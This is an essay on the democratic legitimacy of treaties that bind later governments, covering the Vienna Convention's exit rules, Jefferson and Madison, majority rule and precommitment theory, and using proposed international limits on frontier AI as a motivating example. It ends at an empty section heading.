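# Democratic legitimacy of binding future governments to international commitments

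## What it means to bind a future government by treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Most treaties outlast the governments that conclude them, so they place duties on later governments and on voters who had no say in them. Making a decision harder for later governments to reverse than it was to take is called entrenchment, and constitutional theorists have long disagreed about whether a democracy may do this to itself. Proposals for international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have revived the dispute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the terms such limits might have. Supporters of these limits point to a danger of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The question is whether that danger justifies commitments to which later voters could otherwise fairly object.

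The Paris Agreement on climate change is a mild example of one government binding the next. Barack Obama's administration accepted it for the United States in September 2016, and it took effect on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump, who had promised to abandon it, won the presidential election. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. Under Article 28, however, a state cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and the notice needs another year to take effect. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on the day he took office, eleven weeks later. The wait to leave had constrained Trump's administration little. He had been free to drop Obama's climate policies at home, because the agreement does not oblige a state to reach the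 emissions target it sets for itself.

### The state as the party

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since 1980, sets out the rules on how treaties bind states (Foreign and Commonwealth Office 1980). The United States has signed but not ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 2, a "party" is a state that has consented to the treaty. Governments act only as the state's representatives, and Article 7 lets heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do so by virtue of their office. Once they have given consent in the proper form, the state remains bound through elections, changes of coalition and even revolutions. Article 26 adds the basic rule of treaty law, *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept): a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith.

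A state often becomes bound by a treaty only when it ratifies it, which may happen months or years after signature. A successor government, meaning any government formed after the one that made the commitment, can abandon the commitment much more easily if it takes office before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has only signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. George W. Bush's administration made this clear in 2002 for the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which Bill Clinton's administration had signed at the end of 2000.

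After ratification, international and domestic law can differ on whether a government is free to act. When European Union negotiators sought a promise of compensation in case a future British government withdrew from a new agreement, Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, invoked the principle that no parliament may bind its successor (McCaffrey, 2026, *EU demands 'Farage clause' as part of Keir Starmer's reset talks*). The principle is sound in British constitutional law, so Parliament can repeal any statute that gives a treaty effect inside the United Kingdom. But the repeal would not release the United Kingdom from the treaty, because under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a state may not invoke its internal law to justify a failure to perform. A later domestic law that breaks a treaty but remains valid at home is called a treaty override, which only some constitutions permit.

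Article 46 makes one narrow exception, which lets a state contest its own consent if the government violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance about who may conclude treaties, and the violation was obvious to any state acting in good faith. This might apply if a president ratified a treaty after parliament had voted it down, but it does not apply just because a president who ratified a treaty lawfully later lost an election.

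A successor government that stops performing a treaty has broken it. Under Article 60, a repudiation that the Convention does not allow is a material breach, which entitles the other party to a bilateral treaty to suspend or terminate it. The other party may also have a claim to reparation. Calling an exit "unlawful" therefore means that the state has broken the law and the other side gains remedies, but rarely that anyone can physically prevent the government from leaving.

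### How hard a treaty binds

Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is a state's lawful exit from a treaty. Treaties differ greatly in how difficult they make it.

1. Exit on notice: a state may leave at any time after warning the others. The agreement that founded the World Trade Organization requires six months.
2. Delayed exit: a state must first wait out a fixed period, as under the Paris Agreement.
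3. Exit with a charge: a state may leave but owes money for doing so, as in the British–EU food agreement of November 2026, under which, according to BriefTea's *UK-EU Treaties*, a summary of BBC reporting, a side that quits within ten years must pay to rebuild border check facilities.
4. Exit only for stated reasons: a state must point to "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests, as under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).
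5. No exit clause: the text is silent, as in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.
6. Duties that continue after exit: a survival clause keeps some obligations in force for years after the state has gone. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for twenty years.

The order is only approximate, since treaties combine these devices. The Energy Charter Treaty lets a state leave on one year's notice once it has been a party for five years, but continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after the state leaves. A charge for leaving may cover only the other side's real costs, so that a successor government pays for the damage its choice causes. If the charge is set above those costs to deter withdrawal, the successor also pays a penalty for choosing to leave.

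A requirement to give reasons for withdrawing is often weaker in practice than on paper, because the state that wants to leave is usually the first judge of whether the events it cites are extraordinary. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had such a requirement, and the United States left in 2002 on six months' notice. Other states may still refuse to accept the claim. According to Finke, for example, the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

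For a democracy, the electoral term is the useful yardstick for how long leaving a treaty takes. Finke draws on a dataset of 86 international agreements in which a notice period of four months falls at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements require longer. Even a year's notice leaves a government elected for four or five years ample time to leave and to govern without the treaty. But Hohnerlein (2022) points out in *Treaty rigidity and domestic democracy* that many investment treaties allow a withdrawal to take effect only after ten to fifteen years. Three or four elections can pass in that time without any of the winners being able to act on the question.

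The scale measures how hard a treaty is to leave, not how much it requires of a state that stays. A treaty with no exit clause and vague duties may constrain a successor less than one that permits exit on six months' notice but fixes tariffs line by line. The scale also omits consequences of leaving that the treaty doesn't mention, since a state that leaves may lose markets, reputation, or a say in the rules the remaining parties go on to make. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a new majority that objects to one chapter must normally withdraw from the whole treaty to escape it, unless the treaty or the other parties allow otherwise.

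### The default rules on exit

Under Article 42, a state may leave a treaty only through the treaty's own provisions or the rules of the Convention. The first of these rules, Article 54, allows a state to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. A successor government can therefore always ask to leave, but any other party can block withdrawal by consent, whether the treaty has two parties or 150.

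Article 56 presumes that a state cannot withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause, unless it is established that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Hohnerlein considers the argument that any treaty reaching deep into domestic policy implies such a right by its nature, but observes that states and international bodies have applied the provision with great caution. For example, when North Korea tried to leave the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could not do so without the agreement of all the other parties. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, took the view that the rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, who keep them despite a change of government.

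That leaves Article 62, on a "fundamental change of circumstances", which a newly elected government might invoke because the electorate has changed its mind. Under the article, a state may not rely on a change unless it meets five conditions. The change must be fundamental, it must concern circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty, and the parties must not have foreseen it. Those circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

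An ordinary change of government meets almost none of these conditions. Every party to a treaty with a democracy foresees that it will hold elections. The other parties consented to an agreement with a state, and it would be odd to say that their consent depended on one political party staying in office. An election also doesn't alter the obligations. A state that owed a 30 per cent cut in some pollutant before the vote owes the same cut afterwards. Only its willingness has changed, and a treaty that released a state for being unwilling would never have bound it.

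Hungary put a much stronger version of the argument to the International Court of Justice. In 1977 the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989. In 1992 its new, freely elected government declared the treaty terminated, citing among other grounds the profound political changes since 1977. The court rejected this argument in its 1997 judgment in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case. The treaty was about energy, flood control and navigation, and the judges did not consider the political conditions of 1977 so closely linked to those purposes that they formed an essential basis of consent. A change of governing party after an election is a smaller change than the end of communist rule, so it can hardly meet the requirements of Article 62.

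A change of policy might still qualify in some cases. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, discussed whether to state outright that it never could. Some members resisted because a radical change of political alignment might make a military alliance treaty unacceptable to both sides. But changes outside the government are clearer candidates. Finke's example, for a treaty limiting AI, is a non-signatory state that gains a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the signatories have.

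### Three meanings of legitimacy

The Danube treaty was legally valid, and the court held that it remained in force, but few people would call it a good example of democratic commitment. Neither government that concluded it had faced a free election, and in 1988 tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Budapest against the dams. Whether the treaty was legitimate depends on which of three senses of the word one uses, and writers on treaties and democracy often switch between them without saying so.

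Legal validity depends on whether the state consented in the way that international and domestic law require, and whether the treaty is still in force. Treaty texts, constitutions and judgments can establish this, often quite precisely, but they cannot show that the rules are fair to later voters. Fairness is a matter of moral justification, which depends on whether citizens who never agreed to a commitment have good reason to accept being bound by it. The evidence for this is mainly argument, though the premises can include factual claims. For example, someone might defend a long lock-in period on the ground that governments tend to abandon sensible policies shortly before elections. Withdrawal records could support or undermine that claim, but they could not establish how much weight the freedom of later voters deserves.

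Public acceptance concerns attitudes and conduct, and the evidence for it comes from surveys, votes, protests and what successor governments do in office. It includes the question of backlash, meaning organised opposition that goes beyond ordinary disagreement and aims to leave, defy or dismantle a treaty. Neither popularity nor protest proves whether a treaty is justified. Majorities, for example, have been content with treaties that treated minorities badly. But some theories of democracy hold that the continuing consent of the governed is part of what justifies authority, and on those theories a lasting and informed rejection of a treaty counts against it morally as well as politically.

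### Initial consent and revisability

Defenders of a disputed treaty commonly reply that an elected parliament approved it. This reply addresses how the commitment was made, including who decided, with what information, and by what vote. Critics are often asking about revisability, the ability of a new majority to change what an earlier one decided. Hohnerlein regards revisability as a core element of democracy in its own right. On this view, law should come from a democratic procedure and remain open to revision in new ones, so a past vote, however fair, does not by itself justify a constraint on future votes.

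A treaty's democratic origin and the ease of leaving it can vary independently. Suppose that 80 per cent of voters approve a treaty in a well-run referendum, and that the treaty has no exit clause. Its democratic origin is about as strong as a treaty's can be, yet someone who was ten years old on the day of the vote will live under it without ever having a comparable choice. Now suppose that a prime minister concludes an agreement without consulting parliament, and that any later government can leave on three months' notice. This agreement has a weak democratic origin but is easy to undo. The Danube treaty had neither a free vote at the start nor a lawful way out for the elected government that inherited it.

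Remedies for one defect often do nothing for the other. Parliamentary approval, longer debate and referendums improve the initial consent. Exit clauses, expiry dates and workable amendment procedures protect revisability. Amendment is usually the weakest of these protections because, under the Vienna Convention's default rules, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. A new majority in one country can propose a change to a treaty among many states, but it needs the agreement of governments that its own voters did not elect. How much revisability a democracy should insist on may also depend on what it has entrenched. *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* argues that entrenching economic policy or cultural traditions in a constitution is more problematic than entrenching the democratic process and the rights that protect individuals.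 A treaty that secures free elections preserves later voters' means of changing other laws, while one that locks in a tariff schedule takes away a choice they might have wanted to make.

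## The philosophical case against binding later voters

A voter who objects to an inherited treaty might mean that other people's promises do not bind her, that a past majority should not outweigh the present one, or that a democracy must be able to correct its mistakes. These objections rest on different premises, so a reply to one often fails to answer the others.

### Consent

In a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson asked whether one generation may bind another. He took it as self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use property and enjoy its produce for a time, without ruining it for the next holder. His other premise was that a society has no rights beyond the sum of its members' rights. He reasoned that a dying man cannot by natural right oblige the next occupant of his land to pay his debts, so a whole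 generation cannot do so either. Jefferson concluded that debts, laws and constitutions all lapse once the people who made them have gone. He believed that nobody had raised the question before, but Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, traces the idea that the earth belongs to the living to seventeenth-century natural-law writers.

People are born and die every day, so Jefferson had to decide when a generation ends. He first imagined a generation whose members all come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. For a real population, he used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, which recorded the ages at which 23,994 people died. A society with that many births a year and the same lifespans would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of these adults would be dead in 18 years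 and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years and made it the limit for all debts and laws. He wrote that enforcing a law for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson also had foreign creditors in mind. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa to pay for its own food and drink, on terms that France would pay no interest for 19 years and 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after. He denied that the next generation would owe the Genoese anything, because one generation stands to another "as one independant nation to another". On that view, a successor government is in the same position as a state that never signed the agreement.

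The rule would restrict treaties less than it seems to. If births were constant and everyone lived to 81, adults would be spread evenly between 21 and 81, and half of them would be dead in 30 years. The limit would then be 30 years, which would rule out a treaty with no expiry date but allow a fifteen-year lock-in or the Energy Charter Treaty's twenty-year survival clause. The rule also doesn't secure consent. In Jefferson's steady population the young replace the dead, so by the end of the 19 years slightly more than half of all adults would have come of age after the vote, and those who voted against the law never consented to it.

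Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He distinguished laws containing promises that the legislature cannot revoke at will from constitutions and ordinary statutes. Treaties fit best among the laws containing such promises. He argued that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state, and that those who enjoy the improvements made by the dead take on the obligations that come with them. A debt incurred to repel a conquest also protects people not yet born, so they may fairly help to pay it, and 19 years might be too short a time to do so. Madison's test was that the debts passed down should not exceed the benefits passed down with them.

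He also thought that constant renewal would be ruinous. Unless the legislature re-enacted each law in time, most property rights would vanish on the expiry date, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and reward the shrewd. States would face a similar problem, since a government that knew an arms treaty would lapse in two years would be foolish not to start preparing.

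Madison's most damaging point concerned majority rule. People born into a society never agreed that the majority should decide. If they cannot assent tacitly, by living under the arrangement without objecting, then no majority may bind them, and Jefferson's principle destroys the self-government he wanted to protect. This seems to me a decisive reply to the claim that only express consent can bind. But Madison inferred assent only "where no positive dissent appears", and disputes about treaties begin when dissent has appeared, for example when voters elect a party that promised to leave. That leaves his test of benefits against burdens, and the generation that makes the commitment judges both. Madison wrote that he would like to see the United States announce Jefferson's principle, as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens, but that he had little hope of it.

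### Political equality

Jefferson was concerned with the dead and the unborn, but most disputes over treaties arise between elections a few years apart, among largely the same voters. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen offered an argument that applies to these disputes. In *Les fondations de la democratie*, a French selection of his writing on majority rule, he starts from the fact that people who live together cannot all have the laws they want. Simple majority rule minimizes the number who live under laws they oppose, and it counts every vote equally. Kelsen added that a minority must be able to become the majority later and change the law, a condition that *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* treats as a core idea of democracy. Losing a vote is tolerable if the same rule would let the losers win later. A majority therefore acts unfairly if it makes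 its own decision harder to repeal than it was to make.

Suppose 100 people pass a law by 51 votes to 49 and require a two-thirds majority to repeal it. Years later, 60 of them want to repeal the law and 40 want to keep it. The law stays, although more people now oppose it than voted for it. Repeal takes 67 votes and blocking repeal takes 34, so each vote to keep the law has about the weight of two votes against it.

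| Majority needed for repeal | Votes to repeal | Votes to block | Weight of a vote to keep the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 | 1.02 |
| Three-fifths | 60 | 41 | 1.46 |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 34 | 1.97 |
| Three-quarters | 75 | 26 | 2.88 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Which law binds the later electorate also depends on who won the first vote. If the 49 had won and entrenched the opposite law, the same later electorate would have been bound by that law as long as at least 34 people still supported it.

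Even Kelsen thought that requiring a qualified majority for laws touching a religious or national minority could come closer to political freedom than deciding everything by simple majority, because the larger group would have to bargain with the smaller one. Under simple majority rule, a bare majority that hardly cares about an issue can outvote a minority that cares a great deal. The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, add that the best voting rule varies with the subject, because a higher threshold makes agreement harder to reach but gives minorities more protection from exploitation. They also deny that entrenchment treats legislatures unequally, since all have the same power if every legislature may bind its successors.

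But giving legislatures equal powers does not give citizens equal votes, and the first legislature to reach a subject gets to use the power on it. Kelsen's defence of qualified majorities supports protecting a minority only against new interference, whereas a high threshold for repeal protects anyone who gains from the existing law, including the powerful. In Austria, grand coalitions repeatedly used their large majorities to write party interests into the constitution. Fidesz did much the same in Hungary after winning enough seats on its own.

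Few treaties require a supermajority at home before a state may leave. They favour the status quo mostly through waiting periods and what a state loses by leaving. But while a lock-in lasts, the bias is stronger than anything in the table, since even 100 voters out of 100 cannot lawfully take their country out unless the other parties agree.

### Correcting mistakes

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a democratic decision as a "caesura in an ongoing discussion". People have to stop arguing at some point to act, but the vote does not prove the losers wrong. The losers may keep making their case, and experience may show that they were right. The argument against entrenchment needs two further premises. The first is that voters who live under a law learn things they could not have known when they adopted it. The second is that this learning is of little use if they may not act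 on it.

Suppose a policy does £1 billion of damage a year and the damage becomes plain after three years. If parliament can repeal the policy within another year, the damage totals £4 billion. If the policy is locked in for fifteen years, the damage totals £15 billion, and most of it comes after the problem is known. Lock-in also gives civil servants and researchers less reason to look for mistakes that no one can correct, and gives opponents less reason to argue carefully. The corrections that do happen tend to be small, because a reform that needs many votes has to win over people who are nearly content with the present law.

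Posner and Vermeule accept that entrenchment prevents later majorities from using new information, but they want to weigh this loss against the benefits of a reliable commitment, case by case. They also observe that a legislature barred from one subject still has plenty of others to discuss. This is a fair answer to a blanket ban on entrenchment, but it offers little to people harmed by a particular entrenched mistake. They also point out that a legislature with bad motives could wreck the economy through taxation, yet nobody would abolish the power to tax. This reply is weaker, because a later legislature can cut a ruinous tax in its first budget.

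The more serious difficulty is that later judgments are not always better. Voters may decide in a panic, or a government may sacrifice a good policy to win an election. These risks are why Jon Elster and Stephen Holmes took an interest in precommitment, and why Jeremy Waldron's criticism of it matters. Habermas's account supports reopening a question after further discussion much more strongly than it supports a reversal that nobody has discussed.

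### Treaties and constitutions compared

Most democracies have a constitution, which also binds later voters, but a people can usually amend it if enough of its own members agree. Some constitutions contain eternity clauses, which forbid any amendment of certain parts, but those of Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador set out a procedure for replacing the whole document. An electorate cannot amend or replace a treaty on its own. If twenty states of 100 voters each have a treaty that they can amend only unanimously, 51 voters in one state can block a change that the other 1,949 want. Those 51 are 2.55 per cent of all the voters, whereas blocking a change that needs a two-thirds majority takes 34 per cent.

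Treaties also often receive less scrutiny at the outset than ordinary legislation. An opinion piece on ConservativeHome, a British centre-right website, argues that a treaty can restrict domestic policy as effectively as a higher law, yet Parliament gives it a fraction of the attention it gives an ordinary bill.

Foreigners have a claim to a say because they have accepted duties in return and a change in one country's conduct may harm them. This justifies consulting them before changing the terms, but it does not justify requiring unanimity, which by Kelsen's standard is as unfair among twenty peoples as within one. Hohnerlein therefore ties the need for an exit to the quality of the amendment procedure. A longer lock-in is easier to accept if a majority of the parties can change the treaty after a process open to more than governments.

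A treaty with an ordinary exit clause is often easier for later voters to undo than a constitution. Many treaties let a simple majority withdraw their country on a year's notice, and no national constitution can be cancelled that way. A treaty is harder to undo than a constitution when it prohibits exit or delays it for a long time.

### When leaving is expensive

Jefferson denied that later voters are free so long as they can repeal a law, writing that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" to an expiry date. Repeal requires a majority to form, find honest representatives and overcome every faction with an interest in delay, while a law with an expiry date lapses without anyone acting. A right to withdraw from a treaty has the same weakness, because the treaty stays in force unless its opponents find the time and votes to end it.

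The cost of leaving raises a separate problem, which depends largely on whether an exit charge is meant to compensate the other side or to deter departure. If a successor government values its freedom from a treaty at £10 billion, and its departure would waste £2 billion of the other side's investment, a £2 billion charge would cover that loss and the government would still leave. A £12 billion charge would keep it in, even though the country would gain far more from leaving than its partner would lose. With no charge, a government that valued its freedom at only £1 billion would leave and cause twice that in damage.

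A charge limited to real costs is therefore compatible with revisability, because the new majority still makes the choice but must take into account the harm it does to others, as a decent government would anyway. Any extra amount meant to deter leaving cannot be justified this way. But even fair compensation can be more than a poor state can pay, and the state may also lose markets and influence by leaving.

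None of this helps if governments refuse to pay. The economist John Kay argues in *Why lashing governments to the mast will always prove futile* that governments in the end always put voters ahead of earlier commitments, and that accountability is worth the drawbacks. Nigel Farage said of the British deal with the European Union, "I would break it". If Kay is right, a heavy exit charge is more likely to lead to a breach than to compliance. But "always" is too strong, because governments do repay debts that their predecessors ran up, including unpopular ones.

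### The paradox of entrenchment

The same ConservativeHome article, written against the proposed charge, argues more generally that entrenchment is democratically legitimate only while a consistent majority, and perhaps a supermajority, agrees with what it protects. The article reasons that a policy with that much support is in no danger of repeal, so entrenchment is legitimate "only to the extent that it is unnecessary". It calls this the "paradox of entrenchment".

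Wide agreement does not make a policy safe, because a party can take power without a majority of voters. Labour won nearly two-thirds of the seats in the House of Commons in 2024 with about a third of the vote, and a government elected that way could leave a treaty that most of the country wanted to keep. Support at home also gives a foreign partner little assurance. If 80 per cent of voters in each of two countries want to disarm, but each country fears the other will cheat or change course, a binding treaty would still be useful to both because neither can rely on the other's opinion polls.

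The premise about legitimacy is also doubtful. If a majority wants to take the vote from an ethnic minority, a rule against doing so is necessary because citizens no longer agree about who should vote, but few supporters of democracy would call the rule illegitimate for that reason. The argument therefore fails for rules that protect the democratic process itself.

The case against binding later voters is much stronger when the commitment fixes ordinary policy. *Democratic revisability* argues that a rule may outlast the broad consensus that produced it, allowing a minority to preserve what most people have come to reject. The original agreement may also have been less free than it looked. In Chile's transition from dictatorship in 1989, the democratic parties accepted appointed senators and autonomy for the armed forces to avoid losing their chance of change. These concessions probably reduced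 the risk of another coup, and later governments spent years removing them. If a treaty fixes an economic policy that a lasting majority has come to oppose after proper debate, and the other parties would lose little if the treaty ended, then it constrains policy only because the majority no longer agrees with it. Its original popularity does not justify keeping it in force.

Despite the flaws in the argument, ConservativeHome draws a sound practical lesson: it is reckless to conclude a treaty that the likely winner of the next election has promised to reject. If negotiators respond to such a promise by making exit harder, they give the opposition good reason to suspect strategic entrenchment, an attempt to defeat political opponents rather than to secure cooperation.

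### Debt, demolition and war

Defenders of entrenchment can point out that governments bind their successors all the time. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that bans bicycles from a park and allows repeal only by a two-thirds majority. Another legislature keeps bicycles out by replacing the concrete paths with gravel. In the first case, a later majority lacks the votes to bring cycling back, and in the second, it is unwilling to pay for new concrete. They ask why the voting rule should be unacceptable if the gravel is acceptable. Levinson and Sachs (2015) extend the comparison to gerrymandering, immigration policy and the transfer of decisions to courts and international bodies, and call the case for policing only formal entrenchment "uneasy".

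Public debt is the nearest parallel to a treaty. In both cases, an outsider has given something in return for a promise, and a successor government that defaults will find it harder to make the next bargain. Madison's test applies to both, since it depends on what later people received. But a debt ends once repaid, and it leaves a new government free to choose which taxes to raise and what other policies to pursue. A treaty on tariffs or emissions may fix the policy itself and have no end date.

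Demolishing a historic station takes it from everyone who comes later. This is harder to reverse than any treaty, and a government needs no special majority to do it. But later governments are still free to build another station if they can find the money. A treaty can oblige them not to build even when they have the land, the money and the votes. Posner and Vermeule would reply that an institutional obstacle is as real as a physical one. That is true of its effects, but it does not follow that the two are equally easy to justify to the people they obstruct.

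War affects later generations more than either. A new government can make peace, but it cannot bring back the dead or restore a lost alliance. Jefferson praised the American constitution for moving the decision to go to war "from those who are to spend to those who are to pay", and he hoped that a limit on public debt would restrain war further. His example suggests that concern about how easily governments start wars is a reason to control wars more tightly, not to worry less about treaties.

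An act cannot be wrong merely because it binds successors, or governments could hardly act at all. The legal scholar Michael Klarman, whom Posner and Vermeule criticise, proposed a narrower objection: a majority may govern the present in ways that unavoidably affect the future, but it may not seek more control over the future than governing the present requires. Posner and Vermeule answer that a reliable commitment is itself a present benefit. For some treaties they are plainly right, because an arms limit is worth little to either side this year if either may drop it next year. But if two like-minded governments promise each other to keep their school curricula unchanged, neither gains much from the other's promise, and the main effect is to keep their successors from changing what is taught.

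## The philosophical case for commitments that outlast a government

People often limit their own later choices, with good reason, because they expect temptation or pressure. Philosophers call this precommitment. A drinker gives a friend her car keys at the start of a party, and a saver puts money where he cannot touch it for ten years. If a whole people can do the same, a treaty that binds a successor government may be an act of self-government rather than a violation of it.

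### Ulysses and the electorate

The standard example of self-binding comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors swim to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Jon Elster built an account of imperfect rationality around the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), János Kis identifies two features that make the ropes compatible with freedom. Ulysses thinks more clearly when he gives the order than he will when he hears the song, so the ropes hold him to his considered plan against an impulse he disowns. He also tells the crew exactly what to do, so they carry out his will rather than their own.

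Politicians and economists had applied the same thought to constitutions. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, quotes John Potter Stockton, a United States senator, who in 1871 called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Friedrich Hayek wrote of Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk. Elster tentatively suggested that an electorate might use periodic elections to protect itself from its own impulsiveness. Similarly, in a calm year, a government might sign a treaty limiting budget deficits because it expects every government, including itself, to overspend before an election.

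The American political theorist Stephen Holmes argued in 1988 that a constitution gives later generations a power they would otherwise lack, even if no one is prone to act rashly. People cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the losers of each vote could reopen the question of who votes and how the votes are counted, no decision would stand. A constitution prevents this by making those rules hard to change.

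Holmes is right that a democracy needs stable rules, but a rule can be stable without being hard to change. *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* points out that parliamentary rules guide a parliament's work even where a simple majority could amend them, because politicians know not to demand institutional reform in every policy argument. Britain, for example, holds its elections under ordinary statutes. Holmes's argument also fits some treaties better than others. Rules on how states will vote, inspect one another and settle disputes help later governments act together, whereas a tariff schedule fixes the outcome.

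### Binding oneself and binding other people

By 2000 Elster had changed his mind. In *Ulysses Unbound* he wrote of his earlier suggestion about elections, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He now thought it misleading to treat a society as one large person. Constitutions may bind others rather than the people who write them, and they may lack the power to bind at all.

Treaties ease one of these doubts and aggravate the other. A self-governing people has no outside party to enforce the limits it sets on itself, but a state that signs a treaty does, because the other signatories can refuse to release it and can retaliate if it breaks the agreement. Their involvement also worsens the problem of binding others. A government that wins 52 per cent of the vote and signs a treaty binds the other 48 per cent along with its own supporters, and the foreign signatories will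 ignore requests for release from either group.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron stressed the difference between one person and many. He accepted that majorities sometimes panic. But panics pass quickly, so delaying the final vote would deal with them and leave the majority in charge. Applied to treaties, this argument would justify requiring a year's notice before withdrawal but not a fifteen-year lock-in, since no electorate panics for that long.

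Waldron's main objection, as Kis sets it out, is that people in a democracy disagree in good faith. Suppose that 55 per cent of voters favour a trade treaty in one decade and 45 per cent in the next, because some have changed their minds, some have died and others have come of age. This shift is unlike a sane person going mad, and the earlier majority has no better claim than the later one to express what the country really wants. Waldron added that Ulysses's crew had precise orders, while judges who apply a constitution must decide for themselves what its abstract principles require. A tribunal must make the same kind of judgement when it decides whether a state gave a foreign investor "fair and equitable treatment".

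The objection from disagreement defeats the Ulysses story as a general defence of entrenchment. The objection is much weaker where voters want the same thing throughout and only officeholders' incentives change, as in economists' models of self-binding.

### Two replies to Waldron

Kis accepts both of Waldron's contrasts but drops the assumption that anyone will become irrational. In his version, people bind themselves to a procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to reach correct decisions, even if everyone involved is calm and public-spirited. They can agree on this while disagreeing about particular decisions, provided they have independent evidence about the procedures.

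Kis's main example compares parliaments with referendums. Condorcet's jury theorem seems to favour referendums, because if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kis replies that voters' accuracy will not stay the same as their number grows. One vote among millions almost never decides the result, so a busy citizen has little reason to study the question, and widely shared ignorance can push many votes in the same wrong direction. A member of parliament has paid time, expert advice and a realistic chance of affecting the outcome. But representatives may give way to voters they believe are mistaken in order to keep office. Judges do not have to do this, so voters who care about minority rights have a reason to let a court review what parliament does.

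Kis relies on control after the event instead of exact orders like the crew's. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and a broad and lasting coalition can overrule a court by amending the constitution. He also argues that Waldron's two objections to courts apply to the parliaments Waldron wants to defend, because most representatives may disagree with most citizens and are not bound by their instructions.

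At the end of the article Kis extends the argument to human rights treaties. States judge their own conduct leniently, so they have reason to supervise one another, and by doing so they "tie their own hands together". He believes that the question of control then raises problems of legal design but not of political principle. This conclusion is too quick, because his theory requires that strong and sustained opposition be able to reverse a ruling. A national parliament can reverse a ruling of its own constitutional court, but it cannot amend a treaty without the other parties. Unless the country can leave the treaty within a reasonable time, its voters lack the control that he says makes the arrangement democratic. His argument therefore works for the European Convention on Human Rights, which a long-standing member may leave on six months' notice, and much less well for a treaty without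 an exit.

Rothwell argues that many commitments arise from nature or social practice, whatever anyone chooses. This challenges an assumption Waldron shares with the people he criticises, that a commitment is genuine only if the person bound by it chose it. Infants die without care and societies dissolve without some protection against violence and hunger, so any society must meet certain conditions to survive. Constitutions protect these conditions because they matter, and they would matter just as much if a constitution left them out. A rule that serves them is therefore no worse for binding people who never agreed to it.

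This helps justify a treaty against genocide more than one on fisheries. Even where survival is plainly at stake, voters may agree on the goal but disagree about how to achieve it, and Rothwell gives no reason why an earlier government's choice of means should prevail. She also uses "legitimacy" unusually, to distinguish actions that serve a given end from those that do not, and she denies that the label confers any special moral status. A later government could accept her whole account and still ask why it must keep a particular treaty.

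### Promises that partners can rely on

Treaties have a justification that national constitutions usually lack, because someone outside the country has given something up in return for the promise. Suppose a country must spend £10 billion closing factories to receive £1 billion a year in benefits for as long as its partner keeps a treaty. The partner holds an election every four years, and each one has an even chance of producing a government that leaves the treaty at once. The treaty will last eight years on average, so the country should refuse it. If the partner cannot leave during the first eight years, the average rises to twelve years and the treaty becomes worthwhile for both.

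The example also shows how much binding this argument can justify. The eight-year lock-in stops voters from deciding the question at one election. A thirty-year lock-in would do so at seven, which is more than the country closing its factories needs. That country would be equally safe without a lock-in if a partner that left early had to refund the spending not yet recovered, which would be £6 billion after four years.

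Defenders of commitments that outlast a government say that they increase a country's freedom. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that companies benefit from their "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company without it. Similarly, a state that can bind itself can make promises that others trust. The government that signs benefits first, but its successors inherit that trust and can use it to make their own agreements. This gives a successor good reason to keep most treaties it dislikes, though it does not excuse the earlier government for signing a bad one.

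### Protecting elections and rights

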